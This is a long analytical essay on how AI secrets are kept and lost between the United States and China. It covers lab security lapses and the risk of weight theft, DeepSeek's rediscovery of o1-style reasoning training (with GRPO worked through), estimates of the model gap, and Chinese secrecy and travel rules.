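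The public record contains much less about AI companies. According to Babel, American officials warned technology start-ups in 2024 that foreign adversaries, including China, had stepped up efforts to obtain their confidential data. This is evidence of attempts in general, but it does not establish that hackers got into any particular AI laboratory.

The best-known confirmed intrusion is the 2023 break-in at OpenAI's internal forum. The hacker, apparently not a foreign agent, could learn something useful without reaching the model weights. On RAND's scale, this was a fairly basic failure to protect insights, since need-to-know sharing begins at level 2.

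Anthropic had several security lapses in the spring of 2026. It exposed information about its Mythos Preview model through a badly configured website system, and later published the source code of its Claude Code application by mistake. Then contractors at companies that label its data exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key to models they were not supposed to use. They could use Mythos Preview for about two weeks but took no weights or customer data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic learned of the flaw only from an outside tip, and fixed it within 90 minutes.

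These lapses, none of which involved a known Chinese agent, show that a company with strong controls on its weights can still lose secrets through a supplier or a configuration mistake.

State hackers also misuse AI models as customers. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models to attack a series of real targets, using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers further operations by suspected state groups that used Claude. Such cases are not evidence that anyone had stolen the model.

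As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed that China has stolen the weights of an American frontier model. Meta and Mistral weights leaked in earlier years, but neither leak is known to have been a Chinese theft. Lohn's testimony covers Chinese recruitment, chip smuggling and distillation, but reports no theft of American frontier weights. Ynet notes that the Financial Times report gave no evidence of one.

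This silence is only modest reassurance. Anthropic admits it could not reliably stop a capable state, and a company that can't stop an intruder may not notice one either. A company that did notice might have good reasons not to disclose the theft. China's intelligence services could also run a stolen model on their own servers without anyone outside knowing.

Some indirect evidence points against a large theft. Chinese companies used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. A company that had the weights could have produced as many answers as it liked on its own chips, including the hidden reasoning, so these companies probably did not have the weights of the models they were distilling. This is weaker evidence about the Chinese state, which might keep a stolen model for its own use.

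Lohn thinks China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this is changing as the leading models begin to give their users a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. He also argues that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what it can do, because Anthropic withheld it from general sale. Anthropic also held a list of thousands of newly found software flaws, which would be valuable to any hacker. According to Anthropic's August report, stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company blocks distillation and checks its customers more carefully.

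### Is tight security worth the price?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for government-grade security in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, makes a similar case based on timing. Secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, so a company that waits to start building until it has a model it must keep from China will be too late. Arnold also wants the government to treat the laboratories as national assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on whether a company should aim for the top security levels, but they agree that building takes years and advise companies that might need such protection to begin planning now.

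Arnold's opponents, including the companies and their lobbyists, reply that firms already have every reason to guard their secrets, so the government should let them innovate quickly and use export controls to hold China back. The claim about firms' incentives is weak, because a company loses money if a rival takes its model but does not bear all the harm to the country if that rival is a foreign military. The company also bears the whole loss from a delay, as American competitors that did not slow down take its customers.

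The worry about speed is more serious. Rosen, who wants better security, says it would require companies to isolate their systems, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see, which could slow their work. A slower company also loses some of the lead it is trying to protect.

A hypothetical example shows when better security is worth a delay. A Chinese rival would need 8 months to match a new American model through its own research, but could run the model after 1.5 months if it stole the weights. Better security would delay the American model by about 1.5 months. The rival would keep working during the delay, so without theft it would catch up 6.5 months after the American model was ready. Perfect security would therefore lengthen the average American lead only if the chance of theft without it were above 23%. If the security prevented only half of such thefts, that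 chance would have to be above about 38%.

These are high probabilities for an event that nobody has publicly confirmed. But the example covers only the length of the lead. If the stolen model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, the same delay might be justified even if theft were much less likely. Lasting measures are also easier to justify, since a company pays for a shielded building once and uses it for many models.

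Strict security could also make it harder to recruit and keep staff. Many AI researchers could work almost anywhere, and few chose the profession expecting to live on site, report their relationships or ask permission to visit their parents. The burden would fall hardest on those with family abroad. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which supports level 4, recommends that companies ask employees what they would accept, arguing that rules that ignore employees' views will lead to more inaction. That seems right, although asking employees won't make living on site popular.

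Secrecy also concentrates power. The more a company compartmentalises its work, the fewer people know what it is building and can object. Jacob Coxon could criticise two laboratories from the inside partly because he had seen how they worked. RAND's security level 2 includes whistleblower protection, but employees can report only what they are allowed to see. If the government has to clear everyone who works on the best models, it also gains a say over who may build them.

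On the day of the Financial Times report, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, called for independent evaluators to see inside AI companies' systems. Such inspection would help, but it conflicts with tight access because every evaluator is one more person who could leak. Inspectors with security clearances would reduce that risk, though they would depend on the same government for clearance.

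Much of the dispute concerns levels 4 and 5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could probably begin work on everything up to level 3 now, within a recognisable corporate structure, and the lapses of 2023 and 2026 suggest that much of this work remains. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to". Lohn also wants binding rules, but suggests applying them only to companies with large computing budgets or revenue of at least $500 million. A common rule would reduce the disadvantage of being the first company to slow down.

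The most practical proposal for reaching higher levels is to start with the models that a company uses only internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends at least level 4 for internal models that are more dangerous than anything on sale, such as models without safeguards. A company doesn't need to connect these models to millions of customers, and fewer of its employees need access to them, so the burden of protecting some of the most dangerous weights this way would be tolerable. The proposal would do much less to protect training methods, because the researchers who know them also work on the models the company sells.

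## From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek's R1: a hidden method found again

OpenAI kept the method behind its o1 model secret even from staff outside the "Strawberry tent", the group allowed to know about it. On 12 September 2024 it released an early version called o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, DeepSeek released R1, which had similar abilities, and published its weights and training method. No public evidence shows that anyone stole OpenAI's method, so the case gives some idea of how long secrecy can protect an insight once the product is on sale.

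### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

Users had known since 2022 that language models do better on hard problems when told to "think step by step". In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison described o1, which reasons at length before it answers, as a specialised extension of that trick.

The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), revealed the main step beyond prompting, which was to improve the model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. This training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and abandon an approach that wasn't working. Two charts showed that its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a test for the strongest high-school students, rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. The announcement also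 reproduced o1-preview's chains of thought on several difficult problems. Some of the researchers discussed backtracking and the gains from longer thinking in *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast episode from the investor Sequoia Capital.

OpenAI withheld the training algorithm, the rule for giving rewards and the practice questions. It also showed customers only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. Outsiders could think of several methods that might produce such a model, but they could not tell from the product which one OpenAI had used. It might have scored every step of the reasoning, for instance, or had the model search through many possible continuations, as Go-playing programs do.

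Rivals still learned that using a lot of computing power for reinforcement learning would work, and roughly what the result would look like. Stalin had learned something similar about the atomic bomb from Hiroshima.

### Rewarding right answers

Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe DeepSeek's method in *DeepSeek-R1*, which *Nature* published in revised form that September. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model without any post-training, and first made an experimental model called R1-Zero. They gave it problems whose answers a program could check. In mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the known one and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, it ran the model's solution against prepared tests. The model also earned a reward for putting its reasoning in a marked section before the answer, but nobody graded the reasoning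 itself.

The training program then has to turn these rewards into changes to the weights. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and judges each answer against the rest of the group:

**advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Suppose the question is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 20, and four attempts end in 210, 200, 190 and 400. Only 210 is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The right answer's advantage is (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. The training program adjusts the weights to make the whole text of the first attempt, including its reasoning, more likely and the other three less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for drifting too far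 from an earlier version of itself.

If three of the four attempts had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A right answer therefore counts for more when the model rarely gets the question right. If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, the rewards would not have differed and the model would have learned nothing from them, so developers need questions it can solve only some of the time.

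The usual alternative, an older algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward an answer will earn. This network is often about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory and computing. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, the older algorithm did nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning, so the savings in memory and computing seem more important than any gain in quality.

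R1-Zero answered 32 questions per training step, 16 times each, which produced about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when Guo and colleagues took the most common of 16 answers to each question. Its answers grew longer during training, although nobody had told it to think for longer. It checked its own work more often, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. The paper's main result is that a capable pretrained model can learn to reason this way without any human examples of reasoning.

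R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, Guo and colleagues first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand tidied examples of reasoning and ran reinforcement learning again. They then fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, mostly correct answers from that improved model, and ran another round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

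| Model | Release | Score on the 2024 AIME, one attempt per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 44.6% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 74.4% |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | 77.9% |
| R1 | January 2025 | 79.8% |

These are the companies' own figures for a single test. Epoch AI puts R1 at 139.3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and o1 at 142.7 in a later edition. R1 was therefore close to o1 but probably not its equal overall.

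### Did DeepSeek find it alone?

DeepSeek had the main parts of its method before o1 appeared. A team including Zhihong Shao published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. According to Guo and colleagues, Junxiao Song proposed the algorithm and introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics, and both Song and Shao are among R1's core contributors. DeepSeek still had to apply the method on a large scale to a much stronger base model and let that model write very long answers. OpenAI's announcement probably made it easier to justify using the chips this required.

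Alibaba also released a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which Epoch AI dates to 28 November 2024, 77 days after o1-preview. That speed suggests that the necessary knowledge was already widespread. But it is weaker evidence of independent discovery than DeepSeek's earlier work, because Alibaba had also seen o1, and American agencies later accused it of distillation as well.

OpenAI suspected that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In an appendix to DeepSeek's revised paper, Guo and colleagues reply that V3-Base was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, so V3-Base may have learned from those models indirectly. But they deny deliberately adding text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining.

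That answer is plausible, but it covers only the base model. R1's training reused some of V3's fine-tuning examples, and the finished V3 model helped tidy the reasoning in R1's first examples. If V3's fine-tuning data included answers from OpenAI's models, R1 probably learned something from them too. Outsiders can't settle this without DeepSeek's full training data.

R1-Zero is harder to explain by copying. It had no fine-tuning examples, and OpenAI had hidden nearly all of o1's raw reasoning, so very little of it can have been on the web. Text from OpenAI's older models may have made V3-Base a better starting point, but it could not have supplied GRPO or the reward rule. The paper's intermediate results also suggest that reinforcement learning mattered most. After fine-tuning on the tidied examples, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME, well below R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning then raised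 its score to 74.0%. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples, so a large set of good ones might have done better.

Most likely, DeepSeek developed its own method, knew from o1 that the approach worked, and had some of OpenAI's text in its training data. OpenAI has never published its method, so nobody outside the company can confirm that DeepSeek's is the same, but it has a similar effect.

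In the effective-lead formula, the 130 days are less than OpenAI's full lead, because OpenAI already had the capability before it released o1-preview. They are also not R, the time a rival needs unaided, because DeepSeek had OpenAI's hints. A spy who delivered OpenAI's full recipe on the day of the release could have saved DeepSeek at most 130 days, and in practice less, because DeepSeek would still have had to train a model.

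The method was valuable, but it did not stay secret for long. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. Some of the faster growth may have come from larger training runs and other improvements, but the method was probably still one of the most valuable insights in the field.

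### Measuring the gap in 2026

R1 came unusually close to the American frontier, so it is a poor guide to the typical gap between the two countries. Several groups have estimated that gap by comparing the countries' released models, using different tests and different ways of converting scores into months of lag.

Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of 7 months between 2023 and December 2025, and by at least 4. To measure the gap on a given day, it takes the best Chinese model's score on the index and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap was 14 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model first passed it in May 2024.

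A newer Epoch AI estimate, from May 2026, compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons give similar results. It found that since January 2026 the best open models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average, or 8 points on the index. But at 14 points a year, the frontier takes almost seven months to rise by 8 points.

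The two figures differ because scores jump when new models come out. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. It could be compared with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored slightly higher and came out five months earlier, or with GPT-5, which scored slightly lower and came out more than eight months earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 points out that the first comparison underestimates the gap and the second overestimates it, and prefers to fit a smooth line through each country's results.

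The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fits such lines. It first treats AI models like students sitting an exam, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(θ − δ)</sup>)**

In May 2026, CAISI published a report comparing 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It assumed that a model solves a task half the time when the model's ability equals the task's difficulty, so solving a hard task is better evidence of ability than solving an easy one. The report placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, which means that GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task V4 Pro solves half the time.

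DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only about two months behind. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On one public set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which the model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can train on questions like those in a public test, deliberately or not, so the unpublished tests are better evidence. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the result, but it committed to its tests in advance and reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

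Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simpler method and applies it only to hacking. For each new open-weight model, it finds an older closed model that does about as well, then counts the months between their releases. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

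| Comparison | Estimated lag | How the lag is found |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 7 months on average | Days since the best American model last scored as low |
| Best open-weight and closed models, early 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average | Scores on the same index |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models (CAISI) | About 8 months | Fitted ability over 16 benchmarks |
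| GLM-5.2 and closed models on hacking (AISI) | 4 to 7 months | Matching with an older model of similar skill |

V4 Pro's estimated lag depends heavily on these choices. It was two months by DeepSeek's figures, five on AISI's short hacking tasks and eight on CAISI's broader set. Four to eight months is a reasonable range for the lag in general ability in the first half of 2026.

AISI's range for hacking may already be too low. It warned that its results did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which did better than GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the leading American models on offensive tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because its testers did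 not try to get the best performance out of them.

The same gap can sound much smaller when measured in test scores instead of months. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. That is consistent with a lag of several months, because if the leading models all do well on a test, their scores will be close even if the follower reached that level half a year later.

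### Models still inside the companies

All of these estimates compare released models, so they miss the better models that companies often have in-house. When OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 44.6% on the AIME, it already had an unreleased model, o1, that scored 74.4%.

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, shows how this affects the measured lag. Epoch AI dates o3's announcement to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025. In Epoch AI's May 2026 data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores slightly above o3. It came out nine months after o3's release but thirteen months after the announcement. The thirteen-month lag is fairer to OpenAI if the model it announced was as good as the one it released.

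Chinese companies may hold models back too. The lag between the two sides' internal models is therefore the public lag, plus the time the American company waited before release, minus the time the Chinese company waited, though outsiders rarely know how long either waited. With a public lag of eight months, an American wait of four and a Chinese wait of one, the internal lag would be eleven months. If the Chinese company waited longer than the American one, the public lag would overstate the internal lag.

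Keeping a model private also denies rivals the hints they could get from its release. If OpenAI had used o1 only internally and said nothing about it, DeepSeek's researchers would have had no charts to encourage them and no sample reasoning to study. But they would still have had GRPO, rule-based rewards and a strong base model, and might well have tried the same experiment.

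## What China hides and what it publishes

Chinese AI companies publish a good deal about their models, while the state increasingly restricts the people who build them and hides most of its military work. DeepSeek, for example, published how it trained R1, but within weeks of the model's release some of its researchers reportedly could no longer travel abroad freely.

### Secrecy in the published rules

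China's broadest secrecy law is the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), in force since May 2024. It covers matters that are vital to national security and interests and that officials have classified through a legal procedure. Science and technology is one of its seven categories of secrets. Companies and ordinary citizens must guard these secrets too. The 2024 revision kept the original definition of a state secret, which the American law firm WilmerHale describes as broad in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024).

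A valuable commercial training method isn't automatically a state secret, but an engineer may struggle to know in advance what is secret. Secrecy officials can decide during a leak investigation whether what leaked was a state secret, according to the final text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024).

In China, people with access to classified work need approval to go abroad. After they leave the job, they face restrictions on travel and new employment for a "declassification period". The United States did something similar to Qian Xuesen when it kept him in the country until his knowledge had gone out of date. Chinese companies that do weapons research need a secrecy licence. Officials must also prevent leaks that arise when someone combines separate pieces of data, as foreign analysts often do.

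The revision also protects "work secrets", unclassified government information whose release could do some harm. This worried some foreign businesses, but Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the change was not aimed at them. A July 2023 change to the Counter-Espionage Law probably affects them more. It expanded the definition of espionage beyond state secrets and intelligence to cover other documents and data related to national security, which made collecting unclassified records in China riskier.

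The *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017) requires every organisation and citizen to assist state intelligence work "in accordance with the law" and to keep its secrets. An AI company in Beijing could therefore hardly refuse a request from the intelligence services or disclose one. But the law is not evidence that any particular company or researcher has received one.

The newest rule, in force since 15 September 2026, gives the commerce ministry and other departments explicit power to stop a Chinese citizen from going abroad if he has broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. They must normally give him written reasons, unless that could affect national security, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The regulation sets no time limit for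 these bans. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* reported that the government had issued no guidance on how it would apply the bans.

Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) reports that China's immigration agency insisted the regulation would not restrict normal activities. The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) likewise stress that officials may ban someone from leaving the country only for a violation, not merely because of the person's job or employer. But they also advise companies to consider whether a conversation abroad could count as a transfer of controlled technology. American laboratories have a similar problem with deemed exports, but an American engineer who makes a mistake doesn't usually lose the right to leave the country.

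### Travel limits known from unnamed sources

Reports of wider travel limits rest on unnamed sources. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 February 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. According to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), the officials feared that travellers might reveal confidential information or that the Americans might detain them as bargaining chips. The officials had in mind Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, a senior executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at America's request, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*. Those who did travel had to report their contacts in detail when they returned. GZERO Media (2025) describes these measures as warnings from local officials, with no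 formal ban.

At about the same time, Osawa and Liu reported in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that DeepSeek's executives had forbidden some research staff to travel abroad freely, citing three people familiar with the company. The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns* says affected employees had to hand in their passports, but considers it unclear whether the company or the state was behind the restrictions. Officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, were also screening investors who wanted to meet its managers.

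By May 2026 the state itself required some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank. Previously, some AI engineers only had to report their plans. According to a later Bloomberg report in The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the requirement now also covers the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips.

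Three news organisations obtained these accounts separately, so some restrictions very probably exist, but their extent is much less certain. The ministry that Bloomberg approached did not comment, nor did Alibaba or DeepSeek. The new regulation doesn't explain the reported approvals. It allows bans on people who have broken a rule, and its provision for stopping technology leaks does not mention relatives. Officials may be treating some researchers as holders of state secrets, or simply relying on companies to obey.

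These limits protect tacit knowledge, but they may also cause China to lose some of it. Bloomberg warns that engineers with international ambitions may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, before anyone considers them important enough to stop.

### The founders of Manus

Manus makes AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It started in China in 2022 and later moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In December 2025 the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion.

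In March 2026 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, summoned two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to Beijing, questioned them about foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave China. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to three people who spoke to the Financial Times. The founders faced no charges when the report appeared, and Meta said its purchase of Manus was lawful.

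The government published its decision to block the purchase. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the commission prohibited the deal on 27 April and ordered the parties to undo it. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny points out that it referred to the Manus "project" rather than to a particular company, apparently to cover the Chinese business behind the Singapore one. By August Manus was resuming independent operations, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

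If the Financial Times is right, Beijing stopped Manus's founders from leaving China six months before the new regulation took effect. That is quite possible, because the exit law already allowed bans on national security grounds. The case is a better example of China trying to keep talent and ownership than of secrecy. Manus sold its product around the world and had built it partly on Anthropic's Claude, so it had no frontier model of its own to hide.

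### What the companies give away

DeepSeek has published the weights of its main models along with long technical reports. According to its V3 report, the main training run used 2,048 chips, and training took about 2.8 million chip-hours in total. In February 2025 the company released code for moving data between chips and storing it, among other tasks. Linwei Ding had copied confidential Google documents on much the same kind of engineering.

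DeepSeek even published some of its failures. In the first version of the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues reported that they had tried step-by-step scoring and search, two methods that o1 might have used, and could not make either work well at scale. Researchers usually learn about failures like these from colleagues, and a rival who reads about them can save months. DeepSeek has not released its training data or the complete code for its training runs.

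Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 why the company publishes its work. He argued that keeping a model closed gives only temporary protection when technology is changing fast, and that a company's real advantage is its staff's experience. He also said that publishing earns respect and so helps attract talented people. His argument depends on tacit knowledge staying within the company, so it is consistent with closely watching who leaves.

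Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish their models. A company that is behind gives away less by publishing than the leader would, and it gains users who might otherwise never try its models. Foreign customers who distrust Chinese servers can run an open-weight model on their own, so the developer doesn't have to find scarce chips to serve them. The government's national AI plan of August 2025 also encouraged open-source development.

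The drawback of publishing for China is that American companies can use the results immediately. In March 2026 the American company Cursor acknowledged that it had built its Composer 2 coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. American laboratories also have more chips, so they should be able to adopt Chinese methods quickly.

Some Chinese companies have kept their best models closed. Alibaba offered its largest Qwen3 model only as a service in September 2025. It did the same with Qwen3.6-Plus in April 2026, though it released the weights of smaller models from that family. ByteDance keeps the main models behind its popular Doubao assistant closed. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, both from 2026, are open-weight. Chinese companies therefore did not generally retreat from open weights in the first half of 2026, but those with a large business to protect seem more likely to hold back their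 best models. More companies will have such a business if Chinese models reach the frontier.

### Studying Chinese AI from outside

Foreign analysts have several kinds of public evidence about Chinese AI.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | Training methods, authors, chips used in a particular run | Whatever the authors leave out |
| Procurement notices | What military units and agencies buy, and from whom | Classified contracts, and whether the product works |
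| Company filings | Owners and, for listed companies, revenue and research spending | The finances of private companies such as DeepSeek |
| Satellite images | Buildings, power supply, cooling equipment | Which chips are inside and what they compute |
| Tests of released models | Abilities and weaknesses | Models still inside the companies |

Procurement notices are the best public evidence on China's military AI. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), CSET researchers examined more than 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state defence companies had published in 2020. They found 343 contracts for AI-related equipment and estimated that the military was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on such systems. The contracts show what the armed forces wanted, including autonomous vehicles and tools for analysing intelligence. Secret projects that never advertised for suppliers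 would not appear in these records.

This research may have led China to publish less, so analysts who show how much they can learn from a source risk losing it. In the spring of 2023, China's largest academic database cut off foreign access to some of its collections, and foreign users also had trouble getting company records. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that American think tank studies based on open Chinese sources had alarmed officials in Beijing.

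Z.AI and MiniMax had to disclose their finances to investors when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Z.AI reported spending about 2.2 billion yuan on research in 2024, roughly seven times its revenue. Outsiders can use such figures to estimate the most chips a company could have paid for, but the figures don't cover computing that a government or parent company provides.

The number of advanced chips in China is probably the most important figure that outsiders don't have. In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and filings to identify plans for more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in data centres in China's western deserts. American officials who had worked on the question thought there were about 25,000 such chips in all of China. The documents described what the developers hoped to install, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict, but neither is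 a count of the chips actually in the country.

Satellite images could show whether the developers had finished the buildings, but they would reveal less about computing power, because chips differ so much in efficiency. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system did less than half as much calculation per unit of electricity as Nvidia's best comparable system. An analyst who correctly estimated a data centre's power supply could still be wrong about its computing power by a factor of more than two. American analysts had a similar problem in 1964, when they could see the Lanzhou enrichment plant but not the machinery inside.

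Tests of released models are the most reliable of these methods because anyone can repeat them. If the weights are open, testers can examine a model without the developer's knowledge. But outsiders cannot test a model that a company or the army has never released. A Chinese company with a large unreported stock of chips and a strong unreleased model could therefore appear, from all the public evidence, to be several months behind.

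### American spying on China

The *New York Times* reported in May 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's human sources inside the Chinese government between late 2010 and the end of 2012, including at least a dozen who were killed. The report relied on unnamed current and former American officials, so it has the same weakness as the reports on Chinese travel limits. Investigators disagreed about whether a traitor had identified the sources or China had broken into the system the CIA used to communicate with them.

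Jerry Chun Shing Lee, a former CIA officer, pleaded guilty in 2019 to conspiring to give defence information to China and received a 19-year sentence. Prosecutors did not publicly establish that he had caused the deaths. The people the United States lost would have been very hard to replace. William Burns, then the CIA's director, said in 2023 that the CIA had made progress in rebuilding its network, but he gave no details that outsiders could check.

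The CIA now advertises for sources. In October 2024 it published instructions in Mandarin on how to contact it safely. In May 2025 it released two short films aimed at Chinese officials who feared a purge or resented their superiors, which China's foreign ministry called a political provocation. It released another film, for military officers, in February 2026. Advertising lets a willing official come forward without first meeting an American, which is useful where meetings are dangerous. The films do not show how many people responded, and none was aimed specifically at AI researchers.

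American agencies also spy by hacking. In 2014 American and German newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which showed that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers. China has since made many accusations against the United States. In 2022 it accused the NSA of attacking a university in Xi'an that does military research, and in 2025 of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time. In December 2024 China's cybersecurity emergency centre said that an American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from a research institute for advanced materials and a high-tech company, neither of which it named.

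The Huawei case rests on the NSA's own documents. The later accusations rest mainly on technical reports by Chinese agencies and companies, which outsiders usually can't check fully. They may still be true, since a university that does military research is an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. The only prominent accusation about an AI laboratory is much weaker. When DeepSeek reported large attacks on its service in January 2025, Chinese state media said they came from American internet addresses. But attackers anywhere can route traffic through American computers, and attempts to overload a service are not evidence of theft.

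American rules also limit what the agencies may do with what they find. A 2022 presidential order allows them to collect foreign trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a competitive advantage. An agency that learned of a secret Chinese training method could warn the White House but should not simply hand the method to OpenAI. American spying is therefore better suited to warning the government of a Chinese breakthrough than to helping American laboratories copy it.

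### Few foreigners to recruit

Many Chinese researchers work in American AI, but very few people have moved the other way. China's 2020 census counted about 846,000 foreign residents, or 0.06% of the population. Liang said in 2024 that the team behind DeepSeek's V2 model did not even include Chinese researchers who had returned from abroad. Chinese laboratories do employ some foreigners, but probably far too few for an American intelligence service to rely on.

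The CIA would therefore usually have to recruit a Chinese citizen. It could approach him in China, where the security services watch foreign diplomats closely, or wait until he travelled abroad. Rules requiring travel approval and reports on foreign contacts make an approach abroad harder, whether or not officials designed them for that purpose. Pressure through relatives also works less well for Washington than for Beijing, because few Chinese researchers have parents in the United States.

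Researchers who have lived in America, as some of DeepSeek's authors have, are the most obvious exception. Many presumably still have friends there, and an intelligence service could start with those friendships. But Chinese counterintelligence can also use public career records to decide whom to watch.

No public evidence shows that the United States has a source inside a Chinese AI laboratory or has stolen unpublished models from one. This is weak evidence that neither is true, because a successful operation would also leave no public evidence.

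### Who sees more, and who publishes more

China has more ways to learn about American AI research than the United States has to learn about China's. It can draw on a large Chinese-born research community, American companies that sell access to their best models, and American laboratories that admit they cannot stop a capable state. American intelligence services have fewer people to approach in China and face stricter laws there. This difference doesn't establish how much China has obtained. Some people in the United States believe that China sees far more of American AI research than it reveals of its own, but if that claim is about training methods, it is hard to reconcile with the number of methods that Chinese companies publish.

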